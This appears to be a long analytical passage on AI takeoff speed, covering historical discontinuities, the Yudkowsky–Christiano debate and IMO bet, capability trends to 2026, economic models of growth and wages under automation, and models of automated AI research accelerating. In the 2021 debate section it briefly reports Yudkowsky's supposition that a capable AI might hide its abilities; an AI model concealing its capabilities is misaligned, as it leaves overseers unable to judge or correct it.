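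*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one substantial jump, 15 had a large one and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large and robust jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages about 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition system of 2012, did not cause one in its field's error rate.

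These figures favour the gradual view, but only moderately. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38, or 32%, is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that a third of those, or 8% of all 50, would meet the stricter standard. Even that rate is too high to rule out a jump in AI.

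A technology may also jump on one measure but not on another that matters more. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar. Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 17 jumps across two measures if the trend is fitted with a straight line or an exponential, each equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. None of those jumps reaches ten years if the trend is fitted with a curve that steepens over time.

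### The 2021 exchange and the Olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question, and they soon returned to chimpanzees. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a similar threshold. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities went unused for millions of years. He expected AI companies, which constantly select for usefulness, to pick up such gains as they appeared.

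Yudkowsky granted that aiming for particular abilities should change the curve of AI progress, but not that it guarantees a smooth one. He argued that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals had produced brains general enough for nuclear engineering, which nothing had selected for. Christiano's answer does make the jump from chimpanzees to humans a poor guide to AI progress. But it depends on developers knowing which abilities to aim for, and an ability nobody thought to look for could still appear suddenly.

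They also disagreed about what an outside observer would see. Yudkowsky thought regulators would keep machines such as self-driving cars off the market, and that a capable AI might hide its abilities, so the economy could look normal until very late. A steady rise in ability can also have abrupt effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor academic paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. On self-improvement, Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the acceleration should begin early and gradually.

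Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a bet that would resolve soon, and Christiano (2022) described the one they found in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, would win gold. Christiano put the chance at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

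In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his statement that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. A later commenter under Christiano's post reported that the prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, "with Paul confirming".

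Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the usual rule for weighing forecasters, the weight of his judgement relative to Christiano's should double. Had no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen only by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. In the same post, though, he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous where many companies compete, because few people had invested in automated proof and there was no trend to extend. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that the gold was a small step. Earlier systems could already solve easy and medium problems of this kind, and the AI systems failed to solve the one very hard problem of 2025. The outcome of the bet is better evidence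 that Christiano underestimated the pace of AI than that AI advances in jumps.

### The public record to late 2026

Two public series of AI capability measurements cover the years since GPT-4, and they are better evidence than a single contest. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* put the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The faster rate has been roughly steady since then, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier.

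METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. It put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites later measurements of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about two hours.

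Both series show a change of speed in 2024, though both are partly influenced by what the industry focuses on. METR's tasks are mostly programming, on which AI companies concentrate. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, noticed that growth in the horizon for 80% success seemed to have returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 model. The UK AI Security Institute disagreed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimating that the same horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

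The change in 2024 falls far short of AI Impacts' standard for a substantial jump, which is at least ten extra years of ordinary progress at once. Two years at double speed add only two extra years, spread over many releases. This counts against the 2008 picture of a program that goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Systems have instead become increasingly useful over several years, as Christiano expected. This progress does not refute Yudkowsky's argument about a threshold, because he placed the break at the point where an AI can redesign itself, and human researchers still direct that work.

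The bend is also a problem for the gradual view, because anyone who had extended the trend of early 2024 would have predicted far too little progress. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. It predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027 as this training took up more of the available computing power. If that explanation is right, one change of method roughly doubled the rate of progress. That is a larger effect than Hanson's view of progress through thousands of small insights would suggest, but far smaller than the jump Yudkowsky expects once AI passes a threshold. AI's own contribution to research may explain part of the later progress, as METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests, but neither series can separate that contribution from other causes.

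Christiano's economic prediction is still untested. To double in eight years, the economy would have to grow about 9% a year, roughly three times the usual rate, and even a sharp acceleration in AI since 2024 has had little time to produce such a doubling. For his prediction to hold, that growth must come before AI becomes powerful enough to double the economy in a single year. The faster AI capabilities accelerate, the less time there is for a four-year doubling to come first, so continuous progress could still produce what he calls a fast takeoff.

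As of September 2026, the ECI showed no slowdown. METR's time-horizon series can no longer settle the question, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series would therefore not show a jump in ability at projects that take a person weeks, which include most of the research that would go into building a better AI.

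## What economic models since 2015 say of growth and wages under automation

Economists have also modeled how automation changes world output, the subject of Christiano's forecast. The most influential models treat output as the result of many separate tasks, which machines take over one after another. Growth then depends on how far abundant output from one task can make up for scarce output from another.

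### Output from many tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. People can do every task, and once a task becomes automatable, capital (machines, buildings and computers) can do it instead. The economy multiplies the quantities of all tasks together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If machines do a share α of the tasks, weighted by importance, the result is

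Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. Machines are themselves part of output, so growth pays for more machines, and this effect is stronger the more tasks machines can do. If the economy invests a fixed share of its output, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 3% when they do two-thirds. Capital's share of income equals α, so it rises too.

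History does not look like this. Machines have taken over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet in the United States both the growth rate and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore used a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution between tasks, in a paper to which Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of recursive self-improvement:

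Y = A × [sum of s × x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of tasks of a given kind, x is how much of each task the economy completes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when scarce tasks limit total output.

Suppose machines make 90% of tasks 1,000 times more productive and leave the other 10% as they were. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and output relative to the start is

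1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1/1) = 9.9

Even infinite productivity in the automated tasks would raise output only tenfold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes multiplicative again and output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500.

This calculation keeps everyone in their old tasks, even though the automated tasks now need almost no one. The last column of the table shows the results when workers and other resources can move to wherever they add the most to output.

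| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nobody moves | Output if resources move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 17 times |
| 0.33 | 3.2 times | 28 times |
| 0.5 | 9.9 times | 61 times |
| 0.7 | 88 times | 172 times |
| 1 | 501 times | 501 times |

Moving resources between tasks matters most where tasks substitute poorly, and in the middle row it raises the gain from 10-fold to 61-fold. The elasticity of substitution matters even more, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but that range describes how easily capital replaces labour today and may not hold for tasks that machines have never done.

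### Two centuries of automation with steady growth

With σ below 1, growth can stay steady as automation proceeds. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, the usual example, tractors and fertiliser made food cheap, but people did not eat proportionally more, so they spent most of their extra income on other things. Industries with slower productivity growth became more expensive and came to make up most of total output.

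Aghion and colleagues combined this effect with automation in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1%, people still do 37% of the original tasks after a century and 5% after three centuries, yet output keeps growing at about 2% a year. In one of the paper's simulations, capital's share of income settles at around a third and labour keeps two-thirds, even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. The remaining tasks are essential and expensive, so they continue to account for a large share of the economy.

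Steady growth depends on automation slowing as fewer tasks remain. If machines instead take over 1% of the *original* tasks every year, then with σ at 0.5 and enough capital, growth is about 2% at first, 4% when half the tasks remain and 20% when a tenth remain. Growth could therefore accelerate sharply near full automation even after two centuries of steady growth, depending on how hard the last tasks are to automate.

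In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth, which has averaged roughly 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. But he expects the acceleration to be slowed by "weak links", the tasks that limit output even when others improve greatly. For example, the number of transistors a person can use on a desktop computer has grown 100 million-fold since the 1970s, but productivity has risen far less. If computers did 5% of all tasks infinitely well, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by about 5%.

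Aghion and colleagues refer to a 2015 study by William Nordhaus for the economics of a singularity. Their own model suggests that if machines take over tasks faster than their products get cheaper, capital's share of income should rise, and so should the growth rate if there is enough capital to use in the new tasks. Neither sign appeared over most of the twentieth century, which shows that no explosion was under way then. This is weak evidence about the next few decades, because in the example above most of the acceleration comes in the last quarter of the process.

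### When growth becomes explosive

Once machines can do every task in production, labour no longer limits output, and the formula reduces to Y = A × K when capital is plentiful. Each additional machine adds as much output as the one before, so the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. If A stays constant, so does the growth rate. If A keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, but output does not become infinite in finite time.

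*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a person can, and gets growth of 18% a year. This rate follows directly from the model's parameters. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, a yield of 50%. Subtracting 10 points for wear and tear and 4 for savers' impatience leaves 36, and half of that becomes growth, given how willing savers are to postpone consumption. The yield is about 16% at the start of the simulation, so the result depends on it roughly tripling after full automation.

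Automated research adds a second feedback loop, since more output pays for more research, which raises productivity (A). The loop's strength depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that implies doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling every input would then multiply output by 2.5, which is enough to make growth accelerate.

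Korinek and Suh derive a condition for a finite-time singularity in the case where σ is 1. With the same estimate of research returns, it becomes

(share of production tasks automated) + 0.32 × (share of research tasks automated) > 1

If machines do all production tasks, any automation of research is enough for a singularity. If they do the same share of production and research tasks, that share has to exceed 76%. If they do all research but only a third of production, the sum is 0.65 and there is no singularity. This is because automated researchers are machines, and an economy that still depends on people for most production cannot build them fast enough. Returns may be higher within AI research, which has its own condition for acceleration. When σ is below 1, partial automation cannot sustain an explosion in this way, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit growth.

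Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds no singularity even after machines have taken over all essential work in production and science. Output in his model eventually grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. With the research returns used above, the multiple is 1.32. But he assumes compute grows at a constant exponential rate, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy spend its growing output on more capital, including compute. The disagreement is therefore mostly about this assumption. It also matters less than the word "singularity" suggests, because output in Restrepo's model would still grow by 33% a year if compute grew by 25% a year.

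### The odds of growth at 30% a year

Growth of 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, is the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. At that rate, world output would double every 2.6 years, faster than the four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson adopted this threshold in a 2021 report and tentatively put the probability of crossing it this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They also describe a 2001 model by Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which was about 40% at the time.

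Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. The first is the loop through research. The second is that the economy could grow explosively by building AI workers, even without new ideas. They estimate that about $15,000 of hardware and electricity could perform the computation of a human brain. If AI could do a worker's job with that much computation, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If it is ten times too low, the economy would have to save all its income, so the argument fails at 2023 prices. But those prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

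Their third argument is that a single large rise in output would count as explosive if it came quickly. If machines did 90% of tasks at no cost and σ were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold once resources had moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would average just above 30% a year if this took 17 years, and about 12% if it took 40. They consider this argument the weakest of the three, partly because the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

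They then assess nine objections.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades across most of the world | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Sunlight reaching Earth is about 1,000 times human energy use | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible pace, and the last tasks add most | Unlikely |
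| Unreliable AI keeps people in charge | People would have to keep perhaps a quarter of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official output figures show little systematic error | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Customers prefer human services | Output could still rise 8-fold with 25% of tasks reserved for people | Very unlikely |
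| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None let an economy produce more labour by investing | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits bind | The economy is still far from them | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu's replies vary in quality. On regulation, they point to England, which failed to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. But England was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it at home. The harder question for AI is whether governments would hold back their own economies. They sometimes do, as with nuclear power, though Erdil and Besiroglu consider that a poor comparison. The reply on human services also depends on speed, because an 8-fold rise averages 30% a year only if it takes less than eight years.

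Even if each objection is unlikely to succeed by itself, at least one of them may well succeed. If each of the five "unlikely" objections has a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, each of the four "very unlikely" ones has a 5% chance, and all nine are independent, the chance that none succeeds is only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are not independent. AI that can get around a shortage of energy, for example, can probably also get around a shortage of machines.

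Overall, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all tasks, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. (Their introduction gives even odds for automation and explosive growth together, a bolder claim that they say they do not argue for in the paper.) The models give better support for the possibility of explosive growth than for a specific probability. Nobody has observed an economy in which capital can replace labour completely, so the models extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

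### Wages that rise and then collapse

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each additional worker.

Korinek and Suh show how abruptly the balance can change. One example has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and a σ of 0.2, which means tasks are very poor substitutes. The table gives the results of their formula, with output and the wage both equal to 1 before any automation.

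| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% and above | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In one model, nearly all the gains go to workers until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks. The wage then falls by 85% while machines take over another 8% of the tasks. Once machines do 91%, labour is no longer scarce compared with capital, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages can therefore collapse while people still do work that no machine can do, and decades of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

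The amount of capital is fixed in this example. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate it for four paths, all with σ at 0.5. On the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and both output and wages grow at about 2% indefinitely. On the second, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. On the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. On the fourth, machines quickly take over a large part of all work, but a long tail of human tasks remains. Wages also collapse on this path, but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

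With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Below that rate, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly as automation speeds up. Above 18%, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages fall to their floor. These percentages depend on the high yield that Korinek and Suh assume for capital. With a lower yield, automation would have to be slower to keep wages from falling.

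Slowing automation could therefore raise wages but reduce output. In the 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would start to slow automation in year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have had. People might also limit automation without a government plan, by insisting on human priests, judges or lawmakers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes more modestly that policy should be able to adapt, since the scenarios differ so much.

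Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow pace of the first scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If machines also speed up research, rising productivity raises the minimum level to which wages can fall, and workers can gain even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two additions, so the model does not show which effect would be larger.

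### Wages and the price of compute

Restrepo asks where wages end up in the long run, once AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, which need not. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

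In both kinds, a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that could replace them. If a firm can rent enough compute to replace an accountant for $30,000 a year, it won't pay an equally good accountant more than that. This limit also applies to work that only humans do, because a higher wage would make the work worth automating. Wages need not fall to zero, because a worker frees compute for other valuable uses.

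The economy grows with the stock of compute while wages stay below this ceiling, so labour's share of income tends to zero. The decline could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, four billion workers have 40,000 times the world's present computing capacity, so compute would have to double about 15 times before the upper limit on labour's share fell to one half.

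Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they did before AGI. If that output were worth more than their present work, they would already have moved in an efficient economy. Their present wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones. The argument applies to total wages, not to each worker's, and assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also need land or energy, they must compete with the AI economy for it.

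This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse, because the two models use different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh begin with workers who already use a great deal of capital and earn about 1.4 units. After full automation they earn 0.5, exactly what they would produce without machines. Both models thus put the same floor under wages, and that floor is low for a worker whose present wage depends heavily on machines.

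Restrepo finds that if compute is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and progress in algorithms is the limit, each breakthrough can replace a group of workers at once. A group's wage drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only its members could do.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to fears about wages comes from trade theory. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to make. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe how this argument applies to AI. Even if people are to AI as ants are to people, an AI's time is limited, so it might still gain by leaving some work to people.

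Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up half a report. If the person cooks two meals, the AI saves 2.4 minutes and can write four more reports. The person's hour is therefore worth up to four reports, although the person could have written only one. This comparative advantage gives someone a reason to hire a person who is worse at both tasks.

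If an AI cooks 25 times as fast as a person, nobody will pay the person more per hour than a twenty-fifth of the price of an AI hour. The wage is then at most $2 if an AI hour costs $50, and at most 20 cents if the price falls to $5. A wage can be positive and still be too low to live on. Supervising the person and correcting mistakes may also cost more than the work is worth, in which case nobody will offer them the job.

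Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not reserve any important kind of work for people either. If only people did such work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and assigning compute to it would become worthwhile. He notes that Ricardo's theory does not require both countries to specialise. A large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be in the position of that country. People could still cook meals for sale, but only at the price of meals cooked by AI.

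Competition for scarce resources weakens the guarantee further. Tractors gradually replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some farm work throughout, but that did not help once their feed and pasture cost more than the work was worth. People, unlike horses, can own land, machines and shares, and can vote on how to divide the income from them. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the returns to compute, or treating compute as a public resource. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, one representative household owns all the capital, so its total income can rise while its wage collapses, but a worker without savings would have only the wage.

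## The conditions for automated AI research to keep accelerating

In a growth model of the whole economy, a new idea speeds up research only after it raises output and the extra output pays for more researchers or machines. This loop can be much shorter inside an AI company, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers at once, before the company builds or sells anything. Bostrom described the loop with quantities that had no units, but economists use quantities that people can at least try to measure, and their model gives an exact condition for progress to keep accelerating.

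### From research effort to the rate of progress

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and both Ord and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power for the same AI work. In the model,

new efficiency per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples.

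With a constant number of human researchers, growth therefore fades whenever β is above 0. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting δ absorb the number of chips, gives

new efficiency per year = δ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × A^(1+λ−β)

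Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of efficiency = δ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress keeps accelerating. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His threshold is also 1, but his values of r are not comparable with these.)

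The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past human research, before AI automates the work. If a field's cumulative research effort has doubled every two years and its efficiency has doubled every year, its r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold for acceleration with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps accelerating as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers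 as the one before.

### Acceleration just above the threshold

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.71 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | 7% shorter | 19% shorter |
| Months for the 5th doubling | 10.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
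| Months for the 10th doubling | 20.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Efficiency after two years | 10 times | 23 times | 103 times |
| Months until infinite on paper | never | 90 | 32 |

Passing the threshold does not by itself make progress sudden. If the doubling time stayed at six months, efficiency would reach 16 times its starting level after two years. With β at 0.4, it would reach 23 times, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. Progress with β at 0.4 would become ten times as fast as at the start only after almost seven years and a ten-billion-fold rise in efficiency, and algorithms may run out of room for improvement before then. With β at 0.2, the same speed-up would take 29 months and a rise of about 2,000-fold.

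The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on λ, which measures how well AI researchers work in parallel. If r is 1.25, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 makes each doubling take 13% less time than the last instead of 7%, and moves the theoretical singularity from 90 months away to 46. A forecast that gives only r therefore leaves out an important factor.

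The starting speed also matters. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7, below the threshold for acceleration, but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year, even though progress slows throughout. With an r of 1.25 and the table's six-month first doubling, the same gain takes more than two years.

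Forethought argues that progress could speed up quickly once AI research is automated, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The chips that trained a leading model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Forethought guesses that with full automation, software efficiency could double every one or two months instead of about every six. But the first system able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the rapid speedup wouldn't begin until the system needed less computing power to run.

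### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, is the usual evidence that research becomes less productive over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research. In the model, this means β is above 0. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate for the whole American economy that amounts to an r of about 0.32, far below the threshold.

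Acceleration is still possible when β is above 0, as it is in every column of the table. For example, Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both figures may be too high. An industry can need more and more researchers and still get several doublings of performance for each doubling of research.

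For software, Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who published their methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Use of training data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in formal logic | 3.5 |

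Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields to leading AI systems, but the 90% range for that field is 0.8 to 2.4, which spans the threshold. The range is also too narrow, because the estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field and ignores changes in their skill. In addition, the estimate covers the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

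Forethought raises the figure for two reasons. Techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools, multiply the gains from better training. Software progress also gives models new abilities that efficiency measures partly miss. Forethought thinks each could as much as double r, and its best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because all the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

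If AI researchers work perfectly in parallel, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, and 29% less time when r is 2. The range of 0.5 to 2 therefore covers both rapidly fading progress and an explosion. The two adjustments that produced this range, one upward and one downward, are judgements rather than measurements, and each is about as large as the range itself. The evidence shows that a software explosion is possible, but gives little indication of which outcome is more likely.

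r must fall to 0 as algorithms approach the best that a given amount of hardware allows, whatever its value today. Forethought argues that the first systems able to automate AI research will probably be far below this limit. One reason is that developers will probably train those systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a person's brain uses from birth to adulthood, so there should be much room to make training more efficient. If r is falling over time, an explosion is also more likely if full automation comes early.

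An r of exactly 1 seems too precise to occur by chance, but people could produce the same steady growth through policy. They might restrict AI research whenever progress became alarming and relax the limits when it slowed, as governments tightened and eased lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### How much progress an explosion would compress

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled how fast software would improve if AI research were fully automated and hardware stayed fixed. Their result depends on the initial speed-up, r, the distance to the limits of software and how well AI researchers work in parallel. Forethought's summary of the paper gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress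 here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from both chips and software, although the explosion would improve only software.

These figures leave about a 40% chance of a much smaller effect. They also depend on a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that again extends well below the threshold. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a larger explosion, in which a million-fold improvement in software could turn 30,000 AI experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, each also far more capable.

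The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses. The same version calls the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and says its creators do not put much faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits is especially uncertain, because the estimate came from interviewing people about how far efficiency might improve beyond the human brain. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, one of the model's creators agreed that the range should have been much wider, with more weight on very large explosions.

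### Explosions that need better chips or more factories

A feedback loop through software alone is the fastest route to an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two other loops, which increase the supply of computing power. AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more of them. Combining these loops with software gives the explosions in the table. The last column shows the possible growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

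| Explosion | What AI does | Slowest step | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research on AI software | Training a new model, months | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Also all research on chips | Printing a stock of new chips, many months | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | Also builds and runs the chip industry | Building factories, years | About 90% | 10^23 times |

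The explosions most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest to start. The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate because machines can build more machines without obvious diminishing returns, as in the models of a fully automated economy. Even a small improvement in robot design then makes output grow faster and faster, unless raw materials run short. Research lacks this advantage because each idea only has to be discovered once and the next is harder to find.

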